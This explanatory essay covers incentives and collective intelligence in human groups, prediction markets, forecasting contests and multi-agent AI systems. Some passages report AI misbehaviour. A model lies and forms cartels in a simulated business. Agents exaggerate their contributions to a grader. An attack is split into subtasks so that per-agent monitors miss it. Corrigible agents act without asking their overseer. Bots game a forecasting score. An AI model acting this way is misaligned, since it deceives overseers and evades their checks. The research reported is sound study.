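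It is less clear what would serve as a bonus for an AI agent. Rauba and colleagues argue that the assumption of a rational maximizer is more natural for language models than for people, because developers train the models to optimize objectives. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) proposes a simpler model, in which an agent maximizes the user's payment minus the cost of doing the task. It adds that the maximizer may be the agent's provider, which is easier to accept because a company that sells an agent's services wants money.

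But training a model to score well doesn't ensure that it will work harder for a payment offered later. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as government policies. Rankings fitted to some of each model's choices predicted 94 percent of the others. The researchers told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for a high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is close to chance. The models were capable of better work, since judges preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time when the prompt simply urged them to do well. *Artificial Effort* (2026) similarly found that verbal offers of money had no detectable effect on models' accuracy.

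Models may have had little reason to believe the sponsor or the money was real. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) instead made payoffs part of the rules of a game. An agent could either earn 0.35 from its own task or incur a cost to uncover a hazard facing another agent. Uncovering the hazard earned the team 1, of which the agent kept a fixed share. A self-interested agent should help only if its share exceeds 0.35 plus the cost, or 45 percent when the cost is 0.10. The share at which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched to helping differed from the prediction by an average of 0.013.

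Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, by contrast, helped in 97.9 percent of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff, although it had understood the payoffs perfectly. Its behavior also depended on the setting. Those games used scripted partners, but when models played every role, Fable 5 uncovered the hazard 55.6 percent of the time when doing so was free and 5.6 percent when it cost 0.15. A designer therefore can't assume that a reward that works for one model or setting will work for another.

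Studies of how consistently models choose also give reason for caution. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that models' apparent rationality varies with the prompt, model, version and subject, and isn't evidence of a stable utility function. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes coherence about economic matters, such as risk and return, from the ability to ignore irrelevant features of a question. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites work by Yamin and colleagues that compared models' stated preferences with their choices and found only moderate coherence.

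Training may matter more than any payment because it can change agents' preferences. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, preferences stay fixed and the designer adds a reward to them, as an employer does with a bonus. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that Claude lied and formed cartels in a simulated vending business, and that this behavior disappeared when Anthropic left out training for business and for resisting hostile agents. Anderson also expects that rewarding agents in training for their individual contributions could teach them to exaggerate their work and hide it from colleagues who might take the credit. Difference rewards would not encourage this if the designer could calculate them exactly, but agents can fool a grader who has to judge contributions from the agents' own accounts.

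### Members that accept correction in a group that doesn't

Agents can also cause trouble when they all want what their overseer wants. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, study agents that can act at once, wait for a person's decision or switch themselves off. They count an agent as corrigible if it prefers to wait. Suppose it expects an action to be worth μ, with variance σ², and the person sees the true value but sometimes chooses wrongly. In the paper's model, a larger β means more mistakes, and the agent prefers to wait when

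|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

In the paper's example, two agents each control an advertising campaign and share a manager. Each expects a profit of 0.48 from its own campaign and a loss of 0.48 from the other's. σ² and β both equal 1. If one agent had scrapped its campaign, the other would ask the manager, because 0.48 is below 0.5. But if both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the profit is 0.4 times what the first would earn alone plus 0.6 times what the second would. The table shows what agents 1 and 2, in that order, expect the firm to earn.

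| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 asks, agent 1 expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from asking, so it prefers to launch. If agent 1 launches, agent 2 also prefers to launch. The only equilibrium in which neither agent randomizes is for both to launch without asking, even though each expects a better result if both ask. An agent that asks lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent believes would lose money.

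The inequality shows why agents that are each corrigible alone may not be corrigible as a group. When agent 2 launches, agent 1 considers how much its own campaign would add. The variance is now only 0.32, so agent 1 would ask only if it expected to add 0.16 or less. It expects to add 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384, so it doesn't ask. If the profits of the two campaigns simply added up, each campaign would add the same amount whether or not the other ran, and both agents would still ask. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigible members always make a corrigible group when the values of their actions add up in this way.

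A team bonus wouldn't solve the problem, because both agents already care only about the firm's profit. They disagree about the facts and think the manager may choose wrongly. If the manager never made mistakes, neither agent could lose by asking. Agent 1's choice is also close, since it gains only 0.01 by asking even when agent 2 has scrapped its campaign. In the model, the agents choose simultaneously without communicating. Letting them compare evidence first might help, but it would also let them mislead each other.

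A group can lack other safety properties that each of its members has. Anderson describes hackers who had Claude split a cyberattack into harmless-looking subtasks and pass them to other copies of Claude. A monitor that checks each agent separately can miss such an attack, because the harm is visible only when someone looks at the subtasks together.

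## Laboratory experiments with groups of people

Models of herding predict that people paid for their own accuracy will copy one another. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They divided 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked each group six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and answered every question five times. On two questions the students learned nothing about one another's answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everybody's answers. An estimate within 10 percent of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, and less accurate ones earned 0.70, 0.35 or nothing, so a student could earn at most 42 francs.

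Students who saw others' answers gave estimates that were much closer together, and they became more confident. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an observer had to include about one more student on each side of the middle to bracket it. But the group's error didn't rise, and if anything fell slightly. "Undermine" is therefore too strong a word if a sponsor wants only the group's estimate, though a sponsor who took agreement as a sign of reliability would trust that estimate too much. The diversity prediction theorem implies that the average member became more accurate, and Simon Farrell confirmed this from the same data.

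The ordinary average did badly on these questions. Switzerland has 184 inhabitants per square kilometer, but the students' first guesses averaged 2,644 because a few people guessed far too high. Nearly four times out of five, a student's own first guess was closer to the truth than the average. Lorenz and colleagues therefore averaged the logarithms of the guesses, which gave an estimate of 132 for Switzerland. They also threw out four pranks, in which students typed enormous numbers to make the average or the graph jump, despite a possible reward of 1.40 francs.

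### When copying helps the group

How copying affects a group's average depends on who changes their guess and by how much. The three guesses for the 100-kilogram crate were 80, 110 and 155, with an average of 115. If each person moves halfway to that average, the guesses become 97.5, 112.5 and 135, and the average is still 115. If only the third person moves halfway, the average improves to about 108.

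In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola ran an experiment in which 1,360 people recruited online estimated things such as the calories in a plate of food. The researchers paid them for the accuracy of their final estimates. Of the participants, 1,040 were in networks of 40, where they saw the average answer of their own contacts and could revise twice. In half the networks everyone had the same number of contacts, and in the other half one person had far more than the rest.

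In the equal networks, the spread of answers shrank by 43 percent, but the average person's error fell by 23 percent and the error of the group's average fell by 10 percent. Among the 320 people who revised without seeing anyone else's answers, the spread shrank by only 3 percent. The average improved because inaccurate people revised more than accurate ones, even when their answers started equally far from their contacts' answers. *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* reports the same pattern among clinicians making diagnoses. In the unequal networks, the group's answers moved toward the best-connected member's answer, and the group became more accurate only if that move was toward the truth.

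Spreading influence equally isn't always best. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people in 99 groups. When first guesses clustered symmetrically, groups did better if influence was spread evenly. When a few guesses were wildly high, as in Zurich, groups did better if influence was concentrated. An equally weighted average always includes the wild guesses, but an influential person picked at random is unlikely to have made one. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) likens informal discussion to a network with central members, so whether discussion helps a group also depends on what its members believed beforehand.

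### Paying the group instead of its members

All these people earned money for their own accuracy, so we can't tell from these experiments whether a different payment would have changed how much they copied. Bazazi and colleagues varied the payment. They seated 141 people in 23 groups of four to eight in front of a map of London and asked 16 questions, such as where most of the city's Korean residents live. Each person answered by moving a dot on a phone or tablet, then saw the map again and gave a final answer. In half the trials, a star on the second map marked the average of the group's first answers. Under individual pay, each accurate answer entered the person in a prize draw, while under group pay, everyone in the group entered the draw when the group's average was accurate.

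Under individual pay, the star made people's answers more alike and the group's average less accurate. Bazazi and colleagues put the probability of each effect above 99 percent. Under group pay, there was little evidence of an effect in either direction. The probabilities were 73 percent for diversity and 69 percent for error, where 50 percent would mean no evidence. This fits the idea that people copy to improve their own answers and hold back when copying would deprive the group of what they know.

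The case for group pay is weaker than this contrast suggests. Overall, Bazazi and colleagues found no strong evidence that groups were more diverse or more accurate under one payment than under the other. The effect was clear under individual pay and unclear under group pay, but this doesn't establish that the two effects differ, and the article's main text gives no probability that they do. The article is also inconsistent about whether each group worked under both payments or only one. The loss of diversity can't explain the larger error on its own, because people who all move the same share of the way toward their average don't change that average. Either those who moved less must have had less accurate answers, or people must have changed their answers for other reasons.

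Deffner, Mezey and colleagues (2024), in *Collective incentives reduce over-exploitation of social information in unconstrained human groups*, tested group pay in a search task. They put 160 people into 40 groups of four, and each person steered a figure around a virtual castle courtyard for four rounds of 12 minutes, looking for buried coins. Two rounds had five patches of 48 coins, and the other two had 15 patches of 16. A person on a patch dug up one coin every two seconds, and anyone who saw them digging could come and dig too. In half the groups, each person earned a cent for every coin they collected themselves, while in the other half, each person earned a cent for every coin in their group's average.

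Someone who arrives when a patch has 24 coins left can expect to take 12 of them. The patch then empties sooner but yields no more coins, and one fewer person is looking for the next patch. In the rounds with few, rich patches, people who often joined others' finds collected more coins, but groups did better when fewer members dug at the same patch.

People on individual pay collected about eight fewer coins in rounds with rich patches than in rounds with many small patches, while people on group pay did equally well in both. The advantage of group pay took time to appear. It was only about three coins, and possibly none, in the first round of the experiment, but about 15 coins (90 percent interval 4 to 26) when a group faced rich patches for the second round in a row. Participants averaged roughly 127 coins a round, so a 15-coin advantage is about 12 percent, or 15 cents.

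The evidence on why group pay helped is mixed. People on individual pay were about 6 percentage points more likely than those on group pay to join a patch where they had seen someone digging, but the interval runs from 3 points less likely to 16 points more. The difference was more reliable in a statistical model that used people's movements to infer when they had decided to head for a successful digger. Deffner and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hung and Plott, in which people copied earlier choices less when their pay depended on whether the majority was right.

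Under group pay, each member earned only a quarter of a cent for a coin they dug themselves, which might have tempted them to idle. They did find fewer coins than people on individual pay early in the rounds with small patches, but they caught up. Clicking on coins takes little effort, so the experiment hardly tested free-riding. Group pay reduced the harm that members did to one another, but group members still collected fewer coins on average than another 40 participants who searched the same courtyard alone.

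What group members can see may matter as much as how they are rewarded. In *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans* (Chirkov, Kurvers and colleagues, 2026), 621 people tracked a hidden moving target, alone or in groups of five. Players earned more the closer they were to its center. When a colored sign showed how well each member was doing, people in groups outscored lone players at both target speeds. When members could see one another's positions but not their success, they scored within the margin of error of lone players on the slow target and worse than them on the fast one. In a third set of groups, members could choose to display their success by giving up a few points. These groups only matched lone players on the fast target.

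### How the results bear on rewards for minority views

Bazazi and colleagues contrast their findings with models, such as Mann and Helbing's, that support rewarding individuals for accurate minority views. But their individual payment rewarded any accurate answer, whatever others said, and Mann and Helbing's model also predicts that such a payment will cause herding, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. Neither the London experiment nor the coin search offered a reward for being right when most others were wrong.

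A fair objection to the models is that people can aim for a minority view only if they know what the majority thinks. The star on the map would have shown participants the majority view, but under a minority reward it would also have shown them where not to put their dots.

The small size of the groups also limits what we can conclude about crowds. In a group of five, a person who moves their dot 10 centimeters shifts the group's average by 2 centimeters, enough to affect everyone's chance in the prize draw. In a crowd of 10,000, the same move would shift the average by a hundredth of a millimeter, so a member on group pay would have almost no reason to look at the map. Minority rewards don't weaken as the group grows, because each winner is paid for their own answer. The London sessions lasted about 25 minutes and the coin search less than an hour, too short for people to learn most of the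 ways to exploit a payment scheme. The coin searchers were still changing how they responded to one another when the experiment ended.

### Free-riding in groups

People often work less hard when others share the work, which psychologists call social loafing. The French engineer Max Ringelmann reported in 1913 that when people pulled or pushed together, output per person fell as the group grew, and in a group of eight it was about half of what people achieved alone. But groups also lose force when people pull at slightly different moments, so Ringelmann's figures reflect both poor coordination and low effort.

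Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins separated the effects of lower effort and poor coordination in 1979 by asking students to shout as loudly as they could. The students wore blindfolds and headphones, so the researchers could make them believe others were shouting with them when they were shouting alone. They shouted at 82 percent of their solo level when they thought they had one partner and at 74 percent when they thought they had five. Real groups of six reached only 36 percent of what their members could do separately. Lower effort therefore explained less than half of the loss, and poor coordination explained the rest.

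Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined 78 studies of social loafing in 1993 and found that people working collectively performed 0.44 standard deviations worse, on average, than people working individually. At that size, a typical person working individually outperforms about two-thirds of those working collectively. Loafing was weaker when people cared about the task or the group, and it tended to disappear when others could identify each member's contribution. This agrees with the theory of team pay, in which people loaf because only the group's total output is visible. The average is hard to apply to real teams because many of the studies asked strangers to do dull tasks once.

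Economists study the same problem with public goods games. In a study published in 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had 240 students play one in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each player, including the one who contributed it. A player lost 0.6 tokens on each token contributed, but the group as a whole received 1.6. If all four players contributed everything, each ended up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributed.

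In some rounds, players could then see what each member had contributed and pay to punish one another. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target. Fehr and Gächter changed the groups every round so that nobody met the same person twice and punishers couldn't benefit if their targets behaved better later. Players still punished one another, and the targets were mostly people who had contributed less than average. In the last round without punishment, 59 percent of players contributed nothing, while in the last round with it, 39 percent contributed everything.

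The success of punishment doesn't contradict Holmström's theorem about team pay, because the players could see individual contributions and punishment destroyed money. Those losses can cancel out the gains from cooperation. In a later experiment, Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton found that groups with punishment didn't earn more than groups without it over 10 rounds, but did over 50, because the threat alone eventually was usually enough to keep people contributing. A short experiment can therefore miss a scheme's long-run benefits.

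A sponsor who lets group members fine one another can't count on them to fine only free-riders. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities and reported in 2008 that some players punished others who had contributed at least as much as they had. This antisocial punishment was rare in places such as Boston and Copenhagen, but common in Athens and Muscat, where contributions stayed lower. It was more frequent in societies with weaker norms of civic cooperation and weaker rule of law. Some of it was probably revenge by players who had been fined earlier.

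### Paying reluctant members to contribute

A sponsor can also pay people just for taking part, but that might fill the group with members who don't care about it. Tchernichovski, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing free riders improves collective intelligence in social dilemmas*, tested this in an online game with ratings. Players collected coins on virtual islands and traveled between them on nine types of ferry. Faster ferries left more time for collecting coins. Before each trip, players chose between two types and could look at the average ratings from other players. Afterward they could choose whether to rate the ferry. In one half of the game, each rating earned a small bonus, whether or not it was accurate.

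The bonus doubled the share of trips that players rated, from 35 to 70 percent. It also brought in better ratings. Among players who rated often enough for their ratings to be assessed, the ratings of those who responded to the bonus explained 44 percent of the variation in ferry speed, compared with 20 percent for those whose rating habits didn't change. A second version replaced the ferries with levers that paid out different numbers of coins. The bonus raised the share rated by less, from 37 to 51 percent, but the difference in quality was just as clear, with ratings explaining 65 percent of the variation for those who responded and 31 percent for those who didn't.

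The bonus changed who contributed but didn't make individual players' ratings more accurate. When it stopped halfway through, the players who had responded to it submitted about a third as many ratings, with about the same accuracy as before. Many eager raters gave high scores to almost everything, while those who held back were more critical. Skill at estimating quantities in a separate test explained little or none of the difference.

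Tchernichovski and colleagues then simulated a traveler who relied only on the ratings. With the bonus, the traveler needed about 80 turns to get halfway from guessing to always picking the faster ferry, compared with more than 500 without it. If every rating had been perfectly accurate, the figures would have been 9 and 20 turns, respectively, so the inaccuracy of the ratings slowed learning far more than their scarcity did.

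The reason the reluctant players rated better is less clear. Players who scored higher on an altruism questionnaire rated less accurately, but they filled it in after the game, and playing may have influenced their answers. Tchernichovski and colleagues caution that they can't infer motives from behavior. For instance, some players might have rated every ferry to help themselves remember, and others might have entered careless scores to get ahead of rivals.

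Paying for participation can attract bots. In the experiment, a screening test caught them in about 11 percent of cases in the ordinary pool of online workers, and the researchers excluded their data. A website that paid for every rating would need a similar filter, and bot owners would have longer than one short game to learn how to pass it. The finding is most useful to a sponsor who can't check ratings and so can't pay for accuracy, provided the people who stay silent are real and have used the product.

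### Groups that do well at many tasks

Groups that are paid the same can still differ widely in what they achieve. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this with a general intelligence factor. Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups. In two studies published in 2010, they put 699 people in groups of two to five and gave them tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. A single factor accounted for about 43 percent of the variation in groups' scores in the first study, and it predicted how well the groups later played checkers against a computer.

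The members' average intelligence was only weakly correlated with this factor (0.15). Groups scored higher when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26) and lower when a few people dominated the conversation (−0.41). These are correlations, so they don't establish that making people take turns more equally would make a group more capable.

Critics have disputed both the factor and its causes. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reexamined the data in 2017 and argued that scores on different tasks were too weakly related to support a general factor. They also showed that a few groups making little effort on every task could make such a factor appear. If that happened, the factor partly reflects motivation, which pay might change. The same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies in which members' individual intelligence explained about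 80 percent of the differences between groups. They found no evidence that equal turn-taking mattered.

In 2021 Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' individual skill. The pooled data make it harder to dismiss the factor as an accident of the first two studies, but they don't fully resolve the critics' objections, because measures of how well a group works together can partly reflect how well it is performing.

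These studies compared groups, not payments, so they can't show how much a bonus would achieve relative to a better choice of members or a better way of working. The effects of pay also overlap with those of membership and ways of working. The bonus for rating ferries worked by changing who contributed, and group pay in the courtyard seems to have worked by changing how members used one another's finds. If groups differ as much as Woolley and Riedl report, an experiment on pay needs many groups to separate the effect of payment from chance differences in who was grouped together. Bazazi and colleagues had 23 groups, and Deffner and colleagues had 20 for each kind of pay.

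## Crowds at work: forecasting, prize contests and open rating systems

Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament on world events such as elections and border clashes. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues used it to compare two ways of rewarding forecasters, and published the results in 2017. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or prediction polls. People in the markets traded with play money and were ranked by earnings. People in the polls entered probabilities, alone or in teams, and were ranked by the squared error of their forecasts.

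Over two seasons and 261 questions, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. The researchers then gave extra weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and pushed the resulting average toward 0 or 100 percent. This push can help because people who reach the same conclusion from separate evidence should be more confident together than any of them is alone. After these adjustments, the team polls beat the markets, especially in the early days of long-running questions.

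In a later comparison, Atanasov and colleagues (2024) found markets and team polls statistically tied. Small groups of top forecasters beat larger groups of ordinary ones with either method, so who took part seems to have mattered more than which method was used. But the top forecasters had qualified through their earlier results and may also have worked harder, so the comparison can't separate ability from motivation.

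### Markets with real money

Polymarket, where people bet with cryptocurrency, and Kalshi, an exchange regulated in the United States, have much larger stakes. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang (2025) examined more than 2,500 political contracts from the last five weeks of the 2024 US election campaign. Prices favored the eventual outcome in 93 percent of markets on PredictIt, an older site with low limits on bets, compared with 78 percent on Kalshi and 67 percent on Polymarket. These percentages aren't a fair ranking because the exchanges listed different contracts, some much harder to predict than others. Identical contracts also had different prices on different exchanges, which is stronger evidence of mispricing because traders could have profited by buying on one exchange and selling on another until the gap closed.

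EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as forecast, although forecasts were systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas. Forecasters can be well calibrated without knowing much. If a third of all questions resolve "yes", someone who answers 33 percent every time is perfectly calibrated but gives a sponsor no information specific to any question.

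Prediction markets are known to overprice cheap contracts. Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan (2025) studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that people who bought at less than 10 cents lost over 60 percent of their money. At that rate, a contract priced at 5 cents pays off about 2 percent of the time.

Trading volume can also mislead. In wash trading, people trade with themselves or with accomplices to look active. This needn't move the price, but it makes the price look backed by more money than it is. Polymarket charged no trading fees, and many users expected it to give active traders a digital token, so fake trades cost little and might earn them tokens. Allen Sirolly and colleagues at Columbia University (2025) searched for accounts that traded mostly with one another and soon closed their positions. They estimated that such trades made up about a quarter of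 Polymarket's volume over roughly three years. The share peaked near 60 percent in December 2024, fell below 5 percent in May 2025 and was back at about 20 percent that October.

Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi (2025) tested manipulation by placing bets that shifted the price in 817 randomly chosen markets on Manifold, a site that uses play money. The effect faded but was still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, or with an outside source of probabilities to compare against, recovered better. Because the price shifts were random, the experiment has a comparison group, which most market studies lack. However, traders with real money at stake would have had more reason to correct the price.

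Outside an experiment, it is hard to tell a manipulator from someone with better information. Before the 2024 US presidential election, one French trader used several accounts to bet tens of millions of dollars on Donald Trump, and observers suspected an attempt to influence the campaign. But the trader had privately commissioned polls, and won about $85 million.

Some traders know more because they have inside information. In January 2026 a new Polymarket account made more than $400,000 by betting that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, shortly before US forces captured him. The next month Kalshi fined and suspended one of YouTube star MrBeast's editors, who had traded on markets about the star's videos. Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir (2026) screened Polymarket for suspicious bets and flagged more than 200,000 account-market pairs. These bets won about 70 percent of the time and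 earned $143 million. But the screen selected partly for profit, which raises the success rate, and some of the flagged traders may have been lucky or skilled.

Insiders' trades make the price more accurate, so a sponsor who cares only about the price might welcome them. But their profits come from other traders, who have less reason to do research if they expect to lose to someone who already knows the answer. Insiders may also be able to change the outcome. For example, an editor who has bet that a word will appear in a video can leave it in.

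### How scoring changes what forecasters share

Sempere and Lawsen showed in 2021 that Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site that awards points instead of trading profits, used a score that could reward forecasters for reporting a probability far from what they believed.

The site averaged each forecaster's quadratic penalty over the time a question was open. Suppose a question asks whether a minister will resign this year. There is a 10 percent chance of a resignation in two weeks' time, and if it doesn't happen then, it won't happen at all. A forecaster enters the probability r for the first two weeks and zero afterward. If the minister resigns, the question closes, and the penalty for those two weeks is the whole score. If not, those weeks count for only 2 of the 52 in the average. The expected penalty is

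0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²

which is smallest when r is about 0.74. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10 percent therefore does best to report 74 percent. The remedy is to give each week the same weight however early the question closes. Both terms are then multiplied by 2/52, and the best report is 10 percent again.

Sempere and Lawsen found that early forecasts on a question about Thailand's prime minister were too high, as this flaw would encourage, but they doubted that forecasters had inflated them on purpose. People may have repeated whatever had scored well before. The company behind the site said it had pointed out the flaw during the IARPA tournament, where other participants voted not to fix it. The flaw matters for Atanasov's comparison because the score can reward pushing an average toward 0 or 100 percent even when the original average was right. Sempere and Lawsen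 guessed the effect on the tournament's findings was small.

They also measured how much prizes for the top few places can distort forecasts. In a simulated tournament with five questions and 31 forecasters, a forecaster who knew the true probabilities and reported them finished in the top three only 13.5 percent of the time. Misstating its uncertainty on two questions raised that chance to 17.3 percent. The incentive to misreport was much weaker in tournaments with more than about ten questions, because luck mattered less.

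Competition may discourage discussion too. The ten leading forecasters on Metaculus had commented on a median of 9 percent of the questions they forecast. One of them told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time, especially when there was prize money, after "realizing that it's better for me not to share." Explaining a forecast also takes time, so nobody knows how often the same people would have commented without prizes. A forecaster ranked by accuracy relative to others can also gain by opening several accounts and submitting bad forecasts from them.

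Sempere and Lawsen suggest replacing prizes for the top places with a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets, or paying a team for the accuracy of its joint forecast. Metaculus (2026) is trying a small reward for the group in its Fall 2026 Cup. It promised to add $2,500 to the $5,000 prize pool if the community's forecast beats a guest forecaster's. Someone who expects to win a tenth of the pool would gain $250 if that happened. But a comment that improves the crowd's forecast also helps rivals compete for the rest of the pool, so the bonus may not be enough to persuade the best forecasters to share their insights. One season against one opponent can't show whether the bonus had that effect.

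### People and AI systems in the same contests

AI systems now compete directly with people on Metaculus. In the site's Spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, people took the first two places and an AI came third (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). By August 20, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, and one called laertes led the best human by 661 points to 621 (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). An AI went on to win the Cup for the first time, Hindustan Times reported in September (*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026).

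A high rank means less when most entrants hardly take part. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot built on Anthropic's Claude finished the spring Cup 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3 percent. But only 54 entrants forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among those 54.

Metaculus's FutureEval series compares teams instead. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happens, the bots' score against the professionals is

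100 × ln(bots' probability/professionals' probability)

If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities they gave to "no". *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to rule out chance. The last column of the table converts each season's lead into the typical ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome.

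| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question | Professionals' probability for the actual outcome, relative to the bots' |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 | 12% higher |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 | 9% higher |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 | 19% higher |
| Q2 2025 | 20.0 | 22% higher |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 1.3% higher |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 0.3% higher |

A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten, trailing the professionals by 12.08 points. In the spring round, adding more bots stopped helping after about ten, probably partly because the additional bots were weaker. The bots may also make similar mistakes, since *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that nine of the ten best-placed makers who answered a survey used the same model, GPT-5.4. Like the five forecasters who all studied home demand, bots that share a model and search the same news may have much less information than their number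 suggests.

In the spring round, the professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots had 90 minutes and could not see what the professionals had said. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on separate questions, so luck on the questions used to compare the teams did not affect which bots were chosen.

Bot makers also found weaknesses in the scoring. Some questions had whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, but allowed forecasts to spread probability over fractions too. Some bots put all their probability on whole numbers, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution" because its graph has so many spikes. This raised the bots' scores without making their forecasts any better informed. People couldn't easily do the same because they had to draw their forecasts by clicking on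 a screen. Metaculus converted the questions to a format that removed the advantage.

Copying also complicates comparisons between AI and human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably caught up with elite human forecasters on its benchmark. The benchmark takes some of its questions from markets and gives forecasters the current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the forecasters tested would have scored better by repeating that price, and that none clearly beat it after accounting for luck. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI tied to market prices will overreact whenever the market does. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells human forecasts, but the objection matters for any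 crowd that includes AI. If bots copy the market and traders then follow the bots, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

On short-term questions like these, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. To find out whether adding AI systems improves a human crowd's forecast, a platform would have to calculate the forecast with and without them on the same questions, and check whether people put in less effort once they had joined.

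### Ten red balloons

Some tasks depend more on having people in the right place than on expertise. On December 5, 2009, DARPA, the US military's research agency, moored ten red weather balloons at undisclosed locations across the continental United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did it in 8 hours and 52 minutes. Galen Pickard and colleagues, who had run the team, explained their method in the journal *Science* in 2011.

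They set aside $4,000 for each balloon. The first person to report its correct location would receive $2,000, whoever had recruited that person would receive $1,000, the recruiter's own recruiter $500, and so on, halving at each step. If there were k recruiters in the chain, the payments added up to

2,000 + 1,000 + … + 2,000/2ᵏ = 4,000 − 2,000/2ᵏ

The total stayed below $4,000 no matter how long the chain grew, and the team promised the remainder to charity. For example, a finder with two recruiters above them would cost $3,500.

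If the whole $4,000 had gone to the finder, anyone who told a friend about the contest would only have created a rival. Suppose Carla in Boston recruits Dev in Houston under the team's scheme. If Dev finds a balloon there, Carla earns $1,000 for one she would never have seen. Dev loses nothing by signing up through her, because a finder receives $2,000 either way. If Dev lived next door to her, he might report her local balloon first, and she would get $1,000 instead of $2,000. She therefore does best to recruit people who can look where she can't, which is also what the team needed.

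The team recruited almost 4,400 people in the 36 hours before the balloons went up. It received more than 200 reported sightings, but only 30 to 40 were correct. Rivals had a reason to send false reports, since a team that spent time checking them might lose the whole prize, and the scheme did not penalize wrong reports. To check sightings, the team looked for several independent reports of the same place, compared the sender's internet address with the claimed location, and examined photographs.

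Participants could also have made money by using false identities. If Dev had signed up through Carla under an invented name, then used that name to recruit himself, he would have collected $3,000 for his balloon and left Carla only $500. With two invented names, he would have collected $3,500 and left her $250. The sponsor never pays more than $4,000, but genuine recruiters lose their reason to recruit. If each recruiter instead received a flat $100 and the finder received the rest of the $4,000, Dev would gain nothing from inventing recruiters, because each one would reduce his payment as finder by the same $100 it earned him. But Carla could still invent a second recruiter and take another $100 from Dev.

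The MIT team's victory doesn't prove that its payments were better than the alternatives. A team from the Georgia Institute of Technology promised to give its winnings to the Red Cross and still found nine balloons. The teams also differed in their publicity, their contacts and their methods of checking reports, and DARPA ran the contest only once. To isolate the effect of the payments, someone would have to randomly assign different payment schemes to similar groups.

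Strangers recruited quickly can also do damage. In a 2011 DARPA contest to reconstruct shredded documents, a team led by Manuel Cebrian, who had been on the MIT balloon team, let anyone help fit the pieces together. A few attackers pulled apart what others had assembled, and many participants gave up. Sabotage could do more harm here than in the balloon contest, where a false sighting wasted a little of the organizers' time, because a false move in the shared puzzle could destroy everyone's work. A small team that relied on its own software won.

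### Contests for inventions

A sponsor who holds a contest to find a new algorithm has to decide how many people to let in. More entrants mean more approaches, but each entrant has less chance of winning and so less reason to work hard.

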